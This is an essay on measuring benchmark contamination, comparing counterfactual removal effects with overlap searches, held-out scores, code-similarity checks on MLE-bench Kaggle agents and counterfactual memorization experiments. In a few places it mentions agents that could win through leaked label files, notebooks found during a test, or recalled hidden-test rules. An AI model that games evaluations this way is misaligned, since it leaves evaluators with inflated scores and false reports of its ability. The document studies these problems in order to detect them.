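# Counterfactual definitions of contamination: would an AI system still succeed if particular documents had been left out of its training data?

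## What the counterfactual definition says and what it is meant to replace

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers publish benchmark scores to compare models and show progress. The scores are hard to interpret when a model's training data included the tasks or their solutions, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination. Contamination is a persistent concern with large language models, which are trained on trillions of words of text, much of it copied from the public web. That text could include almost any test that has been online for a few years.

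Benchmarks of machine learning (ML) research are especially exposed to contamination because their tasks tend to come from published work, which tends to come with published solutions. In these benchmarks, an AI agent (a language model that can write code, run it and react to the results over many steps) builds, improves or replicates an ML system and gets a score for what it produces.

Suppose an agent enters an old competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts public data-science contests. Entrants receive a table of past cases and write a program to predict the missing outcomes in a second table. The most accurate entries win medals. After the contest closed, several winners posted notebooks containing their full code and an explanation of why it worked, and these are still public. The agent's predictions are accurate enough for a medal. The agent may be good at machine learning, or its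 underlying model may have been trained on the winning notebooks and reproduced something close to them.

Under the counterfactual definition, the medal is contaminated when the agent would not have won it, or would have won it much less often, if those notebooks had been left out of the training data. Finding the notebooks in the data does not show that the medal is contaminated, because the agent might have built a medal-winning program without them.

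### The definition as a formula

Write D for all the training data and R for the removal set, the documents that a given test takes out. Then

removal effect = P(success | trained on D) − P(success | trained on D without R)

where P(success) is the probability that the agent wins the medal on any one attempt. Say the agent wins in 60% of attempts. If a model trained without the notebooks wins in 57%, the removal effect is 3 percentage points and the notebooks hardly mattered. If it wins in 5%, the removal effect is 55 points and nearly all of the success rested on them.

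The term on the right is hard to measure directly, because it requires training a new model from scratch without the documents, on D minus R. This is affordable for a small model but very expensive for a large one. Many researchers therefore do the reverse, which is called controlled injection. They add known benchmark material to the training data in known amounts and measure how far the score rises.

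Earlier papers contain versions of this idea. *FictionalQA* (2025) informally describes contamination as a leak of test samples, or of other information about the test set, that "causes inflated performance". *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) comes closest to the formula. It treats exposure to benchmark material like the treatment in a medical trial, with accuracy as the outcome, and the quantity of interest is the effect of exposure on accuracy. But Singh creates the exposure by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small extra dataset) and removes no documents from the original data.

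Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, use a similar-looking formula. They subtract from a model's benchmark score the score that the same model would get on an idealised test free of contamination. The removal effect instead compares the model with one trained without the documents in question, using the same test for both, so nobody has to guess how hard an idealised test would be.

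### What the formula leaves open

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing R. For the Kaggle medal, R could be the winning notebook, every notebook from that contest, or those notebooks plus the forum threads and blog posts that retell the winning solution. Each choice has its own removal effect. A narrow R can give an effect near zero just because several other documents would each have been enough for the system to succeed. Song and colleagues point out that deleting the original test questions still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions and discussions.

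A wide R has the opposite problem. Without any texts about gradient boosting (a standard method for predicting from tables), the system may well fail to win the medal, but few people would call its reliance on those texts contamination. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024; not the Singh of *LeakScale*) note in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* that any model which beats random guessing must have learned to do so from something in its training data. Some definitions of contamination are nevertheless broad. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) compares a contaminated model with an ideal clean one, and one of its levels of contamination covers training data from about the same distribution as the test, such as another random split of the same benchmark. On Kaggle, that could include every contest of the same kind.

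Then there is the gap that R leaves behind. An experimenter can train on less data or fill the gap with other text, and the choice can flip the sign of the result. One experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) makes this plain. It started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared three sets of fine-tuning data:

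| Fine-tuning data | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 15,000 clean samples | 42.47% |
| 10,000 clean samples plus three copies of all six benchmarks (13,735 samples in total) | 53.27% |
| 1.2 million clean samples | 61.18% |

The contaminated model scored 10.8 points higher than the model trained on the small clean set, but 7.9 points lower than the one trained on the large clean set. The small set is the fairer comparison for measuring the effect of removal, since the amounts of data nearly match. Even when the amounts match, the kind of replacement data matters. Replacing the Kaggle notebooks with notebooks from unrelated contests removes only what was particular to this contest, while replacing them with news articles also removes some of the Python training data.

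Everything else about the two training runs should match. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) continued training a 160-million-parameter model for 400 steps, once with benchmark questions mixed in and once without. Both runs had the same number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), number of updates, data order and starting weights. This matching is easy with a model that small. It is harder with a frontier model, because training has several stages and some of the later text may be the output of an earlier model. If the earlier model had learned from the winning notebooks, its output could bring back part of their content even after the originals were deleted. For an agent, the tools, time limit and hardware have to match too.

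Chance affects results both in training and in testing. Two training runs on identical data differ if their starting weights or data order differ, and two attempts by the same agent differ because the model samples its words at random. A hundred attempts by one model are enough to estimate that model's medal rate, but they don't show whether a second training run on the same data would have produced an equally good model. Shihab and colleagues account for variation between training runs by using five pairs of runs. In *LeakScale*, Singh averages 16 generated answers per task under each condition, but the error bars leave out this variation. Repeating measurements is harder with agents, because a single attempt at an ML research task can take hours. Because of this randomness, the definition applies to success rates and not to a single medal, for which no one could measure the effect of removing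 documents.

The last gap in the definition is that "much rarer" has no agreed threshold. A fall in the success rate from 60% to 30% is much larger in percentage points than a fall from 4% to zero, but it only halves the rate, while the smaller fall eliminates success entirely. Neither the difference nor the ratio is obviously the right measure, so it is sensible to publish the success rates both with and without the documents.

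### Definitions by text overlap

Developers commonly test for contamination by checking whether text from the benchmark appears in the training data, and the counterfactual definition is meant to replace this simpler test. They usually search for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. As Singh and colleagues recount, OpenAI counted a GPT-3 test item as contaminated if a single n-gram matched, with n between 8 and 13, but for GPT-4 it checked three random 50-character strings instead. Google's rule for PaLM required more than 70% of an item's n-grams to match, and Meta's rule for Llama 2 allowed small mismatches. Because the rules differ, the same item could count as contaminated under one company's rule but not under another's.

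The practice has not changed much since. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a recent family of open-source models, reports searching the training data for 8-grams from benchmark items and removing documents with an overlap score of 0.85 or higher. The developers removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets, and even in the worst-affected data, matches made up only 0.026% of documents. In the formula's terms, they chose an R and trained on D without R. They did not train a second model on the full D, so the removal effect is still unknown.

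Test items can overlap with training data without the overlap improving a model's score. On two multiple-choice tests of common sense, COPA and SIQA, Singh and colleagues could flag up to about half of the items as overlapping but found no meaningful gain for any model. In mathematics problems, they often found matches on harmless phrases such as "a mosaic with chips of". Searching for overlap can also miss documents that a model's success depends on. In the Kaggle case, a search for the wording of the task would find copies of the competition page, but it could easily miss a winning notebook, the document most likely to have produced the medal, because a notebook consists mostly of code and need not repeat the task description.

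Overlap searches take little compute and remain a reasonable way to find candidates for R, but they cannot show that a success depended on the documents they find.

### Estimated performance gain

Singh and colleagues wanted a definition tied to scores, without the cost of retraining. Their method, ConTAM (Contamination Threshold Analysis Method), begins with an overlap rule that gives every benchmark item a contamination score between 0 and 1. A threshold then splits the benchmark into flagged items and clean items, and the estimated performance gain is

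estimated performance gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean items

This simplifies to the share of items flagged, multiplied by the difference between the scores on flagged and clean items. For each model and benchmark, the researchers chose the threshold at which the gain stood out most clearly from statistical noise. They applied the method to 13 benchmarks and seven models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. The largest model's estimated gain was about 18 points on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. Those gains are far larger than most developers had reported for their own models.

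The two groups contain different items, and one group may be easier. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, 40 of them flagged, and the model being tested might have learned nothing from any leaked text. If it solves 80% of the flagged tasks because they are easy, and 50% of the clean ones, it scores 62% overall. The estimated performance gain is the overall score minus the clean score, or 12 points, even though the removal effect is zero.

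Easy and popular problems get copied around the web more than obscure ones, so the questions that overlap with training data may well be easier. They can also be harder. Among the published results that Singh and colleagues collected, the estimated gain for GPT-3 fell as low as −9.8 points on one group of benchmarks. Seeing the answers probably didn't hurt the model that badly, and it is more likely that the rule had flagged harder items. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran into the same problem in an experiment that inserted benchmark answers into pretraining data (the large body of text from which a model first learns). The researchers thought one gap in scores between groups of questions looked like a systematic difference between the groups, not an effect of contamination.

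Singh and colleagues warn that a search over many overlap rules can end up preferring rules that flag easy items. They call their whole analysis correlational and say the missing experiment is to remove the contaminated examples, retrain the model and see whether the score falls.

A more basic problem for ML research benchmarks is that the method needs a decent number of items on each side of the threshold, so it fails when almost everything is flagged. If every old Kaggle contest in a benchmark has public notebooks, there is no clean subset to compare with. The removal effect avoids this problem because it compares two models on the same task.

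### The Anti-Hack score

A more recent proposal begins with much stronger evidence that test items were in the training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four publicly available base models (models that have had only their first, general stage of training) a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing past the answer. Some then reproduced other questions from the same test set word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the HumanEval problems with their reference solutions, and in one of them it copied a spelling mistake from the original. It is hard to see how it could have done so without training on the test set.

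The researchers then computed an Anti-Hack score, which counts every item a model had reproduced as wrong but keeps it in the total. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved ERNIE from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost only about 1.5 points.

For the items a model reproduced, the Anti-Hack loss equals the removal effect only if the same model trained without the leak would have failed all of them. If it would have solved some, the loss overstates the model's dependence on the leak. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.66. DeepSeek's model, which reproduced 9.1% of the same problems, still scores 67.84 after losing all credit for them, so a current model can evidently solve most of HumanEval without being able to recite it. A version of ERNIE trained without the test set would surely score well above 3.66, though we would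 have to train it to find out how far above.

The formula gives zero credit for matches on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, even though Qin and colleagues say these matches are not evidence of leakage. The test consists of twin sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that has seen one twin can produce the other without having seen it. The penalty lowers DeepSeek's score on the test from 83.98 to 73.80, which accounts for about a third of its average loss.

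The result also depends heavily on the matching rule. On HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, ERNIE's Anti-Hack score is 78.66 if a match requires both the question and the reference solution, but 1.22 if the question alone is enough. The choice of rule changes neither ERNIE's training data nor what ERNIE would have done without the leak.

All of these benchmarks have short answers that a program can compare word for word. A Kaggle submission has no single reference text, and an agent could rely heavily on a notebook while renaming every variable. Qin and colleagues also tested agents on command-line tasks, which are closer to ML research. On 9 of 63 tasks, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated what looked like rules from the hidden tests that were not in its instructions. The older Kimi-K3 did so on one. This suggests that test material reached the newer model,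 but the count does not show whether the model would have failed those nine tasks without it.

### Leaked items and leaked source material

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify contamination by whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. In direct contamination, the test item itself leaked, perhaps in paraphrase or translation, so privacy would have prevented it. In derivative contamination, the training data instead contained the material from which someone wrote the item, so privacy would not have helped. Their example of the derivative case is a private clinical genomics benchmark whose questions never leaked but were built from case reports already published on the web.

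The Kaggle medal is a derivative case. Even if whoever turned the contest into a benchmark task had kept the task files secret from the first day, the winning notebooks would still have been online, as they had been for years. It is an extreme case, though, because a winning notebook is a complete solution, while a case report contains the facts behind a question.

There are five types in all, and each implies a different removal set:

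| Type | What it would look like on Kaggle | What R would have to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The benchmark's own task files and answers are in the training data | Copies of those files, including paraphrases |
| Derivative | The original contest page and its notebooks are in the training data | The pages and notebooks |
| Temporal | The contest was to forecast sales, and the real sales figures came out before training ended | Every document that reports the figures |
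| Distributional | Nothing about this contest, but hundreds of contests built to the same pattern | A whole genre of documents |
| Acquired | The agent finds the winning notebook on the web during the test | Nothing: the answer did not come from training |

The bottom row shows a limit of the counterfactual definition. An agent that looks up the notebook while it works has an inflated score but may have a removal effect of zero. Retraining can't detect this, so it has to be checked by blocking web access and reading the agent's logs.

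Outside readers can rarely tell which row applies. Angulo and colleagues audited 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports. None fully stated how it had dealt with leaked source material, and only 11% mentioned it at all.

They also restrict contamination to cases where prior access lets a system reach the score by some route other than the ability the test is meant to measure. The removal effect has no such condition, because its formula ignores how the system reached the score. If the notebooks had taught the model a method that it can use on any contest, removing them could make it lose the medal just as surely as if it had memorised the code.

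## Kaggle-based benchmarks: what evaluators check when they cannot retrain

*MLE-bench*, the standard benchmark of ML engineering, consists entirely of old Kaggle competitions, so for every task we can ask whether a model would still have earned its medal if the competition's public notebooks had been left out of its training data. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark at OpenAI and tested several language models on it. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o, the model they studied most closely, but they did not train a second version without the Kaggle material. Most people who run MLE-bench today couldn't do so, because they don't have the training data. They rely on checks that don't require retraining, which look for signs that a model remembers a competition or has copied someone's code.

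### How an agent wins a medal

Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 completed competitions and excluded those run by community members. They screened the remaining 586 by hand and kept 75, which range from identifying whales in photographs to predicting how quickly an mRNA vaccine degrades. They rated 22 as low in complexity, meaning an experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution in under two hours, excluding model training time. They rated another 38 as medium and 15 as high (more than ten hours).

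The agent receives the task description and the data, and in the original set-up it has 24 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. It has to submit a file of predictions. A program scores the file and works out where it would have ranked among the human teams. The medal thresholds are Kaggle's own and depend on how many teams entered:

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
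| 0–99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 further teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 further teams |

The headline score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. Some of the contests are more than ten years old, and an agent can use methods and pretrained models that the human entrants didn't have, so it may do well on an old contest without remembering it.

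Chan and colleagues accept that models may have trained on all of Kaggle's public material, including the solutions and the test data. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a contest ends, so in those cases the researchers made a new test set from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. Anyone could therefore have downloaded the answers long before the benchmark existed. In an early experiment, they gave GPT-4's base model the first few rows of the dataset from Kaggle's *Titanic* competition, and it reproduced several more. They also tried to test Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro but gave up because Google's interface kept blocking its outputs as "recitation". This suggests that the model was repeating its training data, although common boilerplate code may have triggered the filter.

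To keep the agent from submitting memorised answers, MLE-bench's rules forbid it to write predictions directly into the submission file and require it to train a separate model to produce them. A language model checks the logs of medal-winning runs for violations, and the researchers reviewed the runs it flagged and found only false alarms. However, an agent doesn't break the rules if it remembers how the Kaggle winners built their model, so the most important removal set for MLE-bench is the winners' notebooks and discussion posts.

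### Medal rates then and now

In the original experiments, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview with AIDE, which won medals in 16.9% of competitions. AIDE is a program built for Kaggle contests that has a model draft, test and improve many scripts. GPT-4o with AIDE won medals in 8.7%, and both figures are now out of date.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, October 2026) reports much higher rates. Its agent, Malena, is one long session in which a language model reads files, writes code and runs it, with a few extra tools for tracking time and submissions. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, it won medals in 62.5% of attempts with the model GLM 5.2 and in 60.0% with Kimi K3. The subset doesn't look easier than the full benchmark, since only 5 of the 30 belong to the low-complexity group. The hardware was better than in 2024, though, and the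 researchers had repaired four of the tasks.

Three of those repairs concern leaks in the files given to the agent, which are separate from its training data. In a contest on finding structures in kidney images, the files included the correct outlines for the test images. In another, on locating smartphones, they included the log the organisers had used to calculate the true positions. In the third, a set of gesture recordings still contained the labels. MLE-bench's maintainers knew about these faults but left them in place to avoid invalidating earlier results. An agent that used such a file could win a medal with a removal effect of zero, as could one that found a notebook on the web during the test.

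The higher rates also limit how much the original contamination tests can show about current agents. A removal effect can't be larger than the success rate of the model trained on everything. Contamination could therefore account for at most 8.7 points of GPT-4o's original score and up to 62.5 points of Malena's score with GLM 5.2. Chan and colleagues found no systematic effect of contamination for GPT-4o, but explicitly declined to guarantee the same result for later models.

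### Familiarity with a competition

In one of their two tests, the researchers checked whether GPT-4o did better in competitions it was more familiar with. A language model predicts each token of a document from the ones before it, and it tends to give the actual tokens higher probabilities if the document was in its training data. For each competition, the researchers averaged the probabilities that GPT-4o's base model gave to the tokens of the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which are typically the winners' accounts of what they did. They found no correlation between this measure of familiarity and the GPT-4o agent's score.

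If all the contests were about equally hard, GPT-4o's scores should rise with familiarity if its results depended heavily on the discussion posts, and show no trend if they didn't depend on them. But contests are not equally hard, and a contest's difficulty may well be related to how much people have written about it.

Suppose a model is very familiar with the pages of a famous contest and barely familiar with those of an obscure one. The famous contest is hard, and the model wins a medal in 40% of attempts but would win in only 10% if the write-ups had been left out of its training. The obscure contest is easy, and the model wins in 40% of attempts either way. Success therefore doesn't correlate with familiarity, even though the write-ups account for 30 of the 40 percentage points in the famous contest. As with the estimated performance gain, the error can also go the other way. If the famous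 contests were the easy ones, success could correlate with familiarity even if the write-ups made no difference.

Comparisons by date have the same problem. In the original experiments, models won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 and struggled with later ones, but the later contests were often harder.

The familiarity measure can give a high score to a clearly written post that the model was not trained on, because plain, predictable English gets high probabilities. It also covers the competition page and the posts but not the notebooks, and a model could be more familiar with the winning code than with the winner's description of it. I therefore give the lack of correlation little weight as evidence about the removal effect on any particular contest.

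### Disguised task descriptions

The other test compares results on the same competitions, so difficulty stays roughly constant. Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 task descriptions by hand to hide their source, removing the competition's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent didn't strictly need. GPT-4o with AIDE then attempted each disguised task ten times and won medals in 8.4% of attempts, compared with 8.5% with the original descriptions.

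The two figures are almost identical but imprecise, with standard errors of 1.0 and 0.6 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about −2.2 to +2.4 points. The disguise could therefore have reduced GPT-4o's medals by more than a quarter without a detectable difference in this experiment.

It is also unclear whether the disguise would prevent a model from recognising a contest that was in its training data. The paper prints one example in full, a contest to predict magnetic interactions between atoms. The disguised version drops the original description's title, project history and list of prizes, but keeps the names of the data files (such as "scalar_coupling_contributions.csv"), the column names and the identification numbers in the sample submission. Any notebook for this contest has to load those files by name, so a model trained on the notebooks could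 recognise the task from the file names alone.

A large drop would have been good evidence that the agent relied on recognising the competition, unless the rewriting had also removed useful information. (In this example it replaced the formula for the score with a one-sentence description.) If there is no drop, there are at least three possible explanations. The notebooks may not have mattered, the agent may have recognised the competition anyway, or it may have learned a method from the notebooks that it can apply without recognising the competition. The removal effect would be zero in the first case and could be large in the other two.

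### Looking for copied code

Evaluators can also compare the agent's program with the public solutions. MLE-bench includes Dolos, a tool that teachers use to catch plagiarism in programming assignments. Dolos converts the code into tokens, ignoring the names of variables and functions, so renaming them doesn't hide a copy. It then fingerprints overlapping runs of 23 tokens in each file and calculates what fraction of the fingerprints two files share.

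Chan and colleagues compared the agents' code with the top 50 notebooks for each competition. The benchmark's rules disqualify an attempt if its similarity to any of these notebooks exceeds 60%. None of the medal-winning submissions from GPT-4o or o1-preview with AIDE exceeded that threshold.

The 60% rule can miss a short program copied from a long notebook. Say an agent's script has 100 fingerprints, all from a notebook with 1,000. The two files share 100 of their 1,000 distinct fingerprints, so their similarity is only 10%, although the agent copied its whole script. Brilliantov and colleagues noticed this problem and instead used containment, the share of the smaller file's tokens that also appear in the larger one. In this example, containment would be 100%.

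They gathered 1,350 public solutions to their 30 competitions and compared each one with every saved version of Malena's code. That made 924,750 pairs, which works out at 685 versions of the code. For a baseline, they compared public solutions with each other:

| Containment | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena's code and public solutions | 0.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
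| Public solutions and each other | 0.8% | 14.3% | 45.3% |

The researchers flagged a pair if its containment and its longest run of matching tokens both exceeded the 95th percentile for public solutions. They flagged none of the 924,750 pairs.

The total is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes every pairing of Malena's code for one competition with a public solution to another, where nobody would expect copying. But it also includes the pairs from the same competition, and none of those was flagged. Mixing the competitions probably made the test stricter, since public solutions to unrelated contests have little code in common, which lowers the threshold. I find this convincing evidence that Malena did not reproduce large pieces of the solutions in the collection. The collection averages only 45 solutions per competition, so the agent could still have copied from a notebook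 outside it.

A second check used embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that similar texts get similar lists. This time the researchers compared only files from the same competition, 62,207 pairs. On the simplest of their three measures, Malena's code was slightly closer to the public solutions at the median than those solutions were to each other (0.773 against 0.735, where 1 is the maximum). At the 99th percentile, where near-copies would show up, Malena's figure was lower (0.919 against 0.968), which again counts against copying. The medians are weak evidence either way, because two people who solve the same problem with the same libraries will write similar programs even if neither has seen the other's.

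If an agent's medals depended on reciting a notebook, these checks should catch many of the cases. They found nothing, which is what we would expect if the agent had learned nothing from the notebooks, but also if it had remembered the winning idea and written new code for it. This last possibility matters most for a capable model, because a model that can write a whole training program from a one-line description has little need to recite someone else's.

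A developer who could retrain the system could use the collection of public solutions as the start of a removal set, but would still need to add the discussion posts.

### Remembering the idea

Malena's own logs contain a case that code comparison can't settle. In a contest on grading eye disease from photographs, the agent arrived at the same technique, pseudo-labelling, with both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. It trained a group of models, used their predictions for the unlabelled test images as provisional labels, and trained again on the enlarged dataset. The two programs differed a good deal. With GLM 5.2, the agent gave the provisional labels less weight, repeated the procedure over several rounds and searched up to 324 combinations of the resulting models, while with Kimi K3 it built a simpler version.

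Brilliantov and colleagues describe this as independent rediscovery, and the two runs shared no information. But they also say the agent borrowed pseudo-labelling from the Kaggle community. Both models may have learned it from the same posts. They may equally have learned it from research papers or from notebooks for other contests, in which case removing everything about the eye-disease contest would change little. The other agents in the comparison never used the technique on this task, even when they ran on the same two models. So if the models did learn it from the contest, that was not enough to make them use it every time.

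Detecting a remembered idea requires comparing strategies, and researchers have tried using a language model to do this. In *MLE-STAR*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built an agent that won medals in 64% of the low-complexity competitions. They had a language model judge whether the agent's solutions were novel compared with top discussion posts on Kaggle. In principle, such a judge can detect that a program follows a winner's plan even when it shares no lines of code with the winner's program.

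Comparing the plans of two solutions does not establish whether one depended on the other. If the winner's post recommends a standard image model and standard ways of varying the training pictures, a competent agent might choose the same things without having read it. The judge would then call the agent's solution unoriginal, although the removal effect was zero. If the post instead contains one decisive trick, such as exploiting a fault in how the organisers split the data, an agent that remembered the trick and added its own engineering might pass as novel, although it would not have won without the post. A verdict of "novel" is therefore hard to interpret without testing how often the judge recognises a winning plan that someone has deliberately rewritten in new code.

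MLE-STAR searches the web for suitable models and example code before it writes its first solution, so if the judge did find a match, the idea could have come from the model's training or from the search. Retraining without the posts would remove only the first of these sources.

Nam and colleagues added the search partly because language models made poor choices without it. For a contest on detecting toxic comments, the models suggested logistic regression, a simple statistical method that the researchers considered a poor fit for the task. This suggests that models, at least those of that time, did not readily recall winning solutions, but the evidence is weak because a model may fail to mention something in one answer and still use it after a few hours of work on the problem.

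### Would a memorised solution come out at the first attempt?

One could argue that a model that had memorised a solution should be able to write it in a single completion, without running the code. By this argument, an agent that needs hours of trial and error to win its medals is solving the problem rather than remembering the answer.

Feedback improves models' results. Brilliantov and colleagues found that GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 did far better when they could inspect the data and run code than when they had to write a complete script from a description, even though they could still correct the script after receiving error messages. More time also helped. On 29 competitions, GLM 5.2 won medals in 36.8% of sessions that allowed up to six hours and one full production run. Malena, using the same model with a full day and unlimited submissions, won medals in 59.4%.

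These figures make it unlikely that the agent was simply typing out finished programs from memory, but they don't show that it would still have won its medals if the notebooks had been left out of its training data. An agent may remember which approach won and still need many runs to make it work. The winner's code may rely on old versions of software libraries or on more hardware than the agent has. MLE-bench also often uses a different test set from the original contest, so the winner's tuned settings may no longer be the best ones.

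Malena's work on the whale contest with GLM 5.2 followed this pattern. In the first saved version of the code, it planned to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, find the most similar known whales and declare a new individual when none was close enough. By the 17th version it had settled on such a pipeline, and in the remaining 63 it only improved the parts, with better image models, higher resolution and new thresholds. The plan could have come from a winner's post or from general knowledge of how to identify individuals in photographs. The improvements don't help decide between the two, since the agent would have needed them either way.

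Memory could matter more in long runs than in short ones. For example, a model might win medals in 20% of single completions and 60% of day-long runs. Without the notebooks in its training data, those figures might be 15% and 25%, because the agent would spend the day improving a worse approach. The removal effect would then be 5 points for single completions and 35 points for day-long runs. Most of the improvement from 20% to 60% would depend on the notebooks, though someone who saw only those two figures would credit it to feedback.

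### Benchmarks built from research papers

In paper-replication benchmarks, the original authors' code is an even more obvious solution document. OpenAI's PaperBench, released in 2025, gives an agent a machine learning paper and requires it to write code that reproduces the results. The rules allow the agent to use the web but not to consult the authors' repository.

That rule blocks what Angulo and colleagues call acquired contamination, where the agent finds the solution during the test, but it doesn't address what the model learned earlier. If the repository was public before the model's knowledge cutoff, the agent may be able to rewrite parts of it from memory, and its logs would contain no visit to a forbidden site. The removal set for such a test would be the repository and any copies or reimplementations of it. The paper can stay in the training data because the agent gets to read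 it anyway. Code comparison would be harder to interpret here than on Kaggle, since two programs that follow the same paper should resemble each other.

NatureBench's tasks come from papers in the Nature family of journals, and the agent has to beat each paper's published result on that paper's test data. Brilliantov and colleagues ran Malena on 40 of these tasks, partly because they were worried about contamination on Kaggle. Malena beat the published result by the required margin on 21.7% of the tasks with GLM 5.2 and 26.7% with Kimi K3.

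A model that reproduced a paper's method exactly from memory would only match the paper's result, and the task is to beat it. On Kaggle, by contrast, a faithful copy of a gold-medal solution should win gold or something close to it. Requiring a model to beat the paper therefore gives some protection against pure recall. Success could still depend on training documents, because a remembered method is an excellent starting point for finding a better one, and the identifiers of the 40 papers date from 2022 to 2025, so the papers could have been in the training data of a 2026 model. The lower success rate also doesn't mean that the Kaggle medals are inflated, since beating a published record is harder than finishing in the top 10% of a contest.

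## Training hundreds of models on random subsets to measure memorization

The checks on Kaggle agents all examine a finished model. To learn what a model would have done without a document, researchers have to train models both with and without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, did this for millions of documents at once by training hundreds of small models on random subsets of the same collection. Their score for a document x is

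counterfactual memorization of x = average accuracy on x of models whose subset contained x − average accuracy on x of models whose subset did not

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The score resembles the removal effect for a removal set of one document, where the task is to predict that document.

### Feldman's long-tail argument

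The formula adapts one for classifiers, such as programs that label photographs, from Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Feldman took the probability that a classifier labels a training example correctly and subtracted the probability that it would do so if trained on everything except that example. If the difference is large, the classifier has memorized the label, because the rest of the data isn't enough to predict it reliably.

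Feldman argued that a good learner needs this kind of memorization, which researchers had tended to treat as a failure to learn. His reason was that natural data have a long tail, with a few common types of example and many rare ones. A collection of bird photographs might contain only one picture of some unusual species. One picture isn't enough to determine whether the species is merely uncommon and will appear again in the test, or so rare that it never will. A learner that memorizes no such pictures will get the uncommon species wrong, so it does best by memorizing them all.

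He also calculated how much a learner's error rises if it doesn't memorize. In one example, the learner sees 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 types, and each type's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the samples are then the only ones of their type, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate roughly 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

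ML research probably has a long tail too, with useful tricks that appear in only one notebook. A medal that depends on such a notebook can still reflect real competence if the model can apply the trick to other contests.

### Sorting the models into two groups

Measuring Feldman's quantity directly means retraining many times without each example, because training runs differ by chance. For a dataset of 50,000 examples, this takes millions of runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each model on a random subset of the data. Any given example is in some of the subsets and missing from others, so the same models can be used for every example.

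Zhang and colleagues applied this to text. They took about 2.1 million documents from a corpus, drew 400 random subsets that each contained a quarter of them, and trained a new model on each subset. For each document, they sorted the models into an IN group (about 100 models whose subsets contained it) and an OUT group (about 300 whose subsets didn't), then calculated the difference between the two groups' average accuracy on that document.

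The table uses invented numbers to show the procedure for six models, each trained on a subset half the size of the full collection. Text A is a news report about one event. Text B is a web page made from a template, with hundreds of near-copies in the collection. Text C is a test article about the same event as Text A and is not in any of the subsets.

| Model | A in its subset? | B in its subset? | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
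|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 70% | 91% | 52% |
| 2 | Yes | No | 66% | 90% | 48% |
| 3 | No | Yes | 31% | 92% | 36% |
| 4 | No | No | 29% | 89% | 40% |
| 5 | Yes | No | 68% | 91% | 50% |
| 6 | No | Yes | 33% | 90% | 38% |

For A, the IN models (1, 2 and 5) average 68% and the OUT models 31%, so its counterfactual memorization is 37 points. For B, the averages are 91% and 90%, so the score is only 1 point, because the models do very well on B even when that particular copy is left out of their training data.

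### Which texts scored high

Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment on three corpora: RealNews (news articles), C4 (general web pages) and the English part of Wiki40B (Wikipedia). They trained each model, which had about 112 million parameters, for 60 passes over its subset, far more than is usual for a language model. The repetition encouraged memorization, and the models began to overfit at around the fifth pass.

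Odd-looking text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, lists, tables and pages that mix languages. One news item all in capitals scored 65 points and a soup recipe 58. Ordinary reports of specific events came next, including one about a school suspending a student, which scored 28. Template pages about stock options scored about 4. Some of the hardest texts also scored low, because even the IN models couldn't learn them.

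Widely repeated text scores low because the OUT models have usually trained on other copies. Zhang and colleagues wanted this, since they were looking for information that a model could have got from only one place. It is a drawback for measuring contamination, because a document can score near zero when several others would have helped the model just as much. A model can also still recite a text that scores low. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found that models reproduced texts with near-copies more closely than unique ones, even though the texts with near-copies had lower scores.

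### Influence on a different text

A benchmark score depends on how a model handles test items, which may not be in the training data. Counterfactual influence covers this case. It uses the same IN and OUT groups for a training document x but compares their accuracy on another text. In the table, the models whose training data included A average 50% on C and the others average 38%, so the influence of A on C is 12 percentage points.

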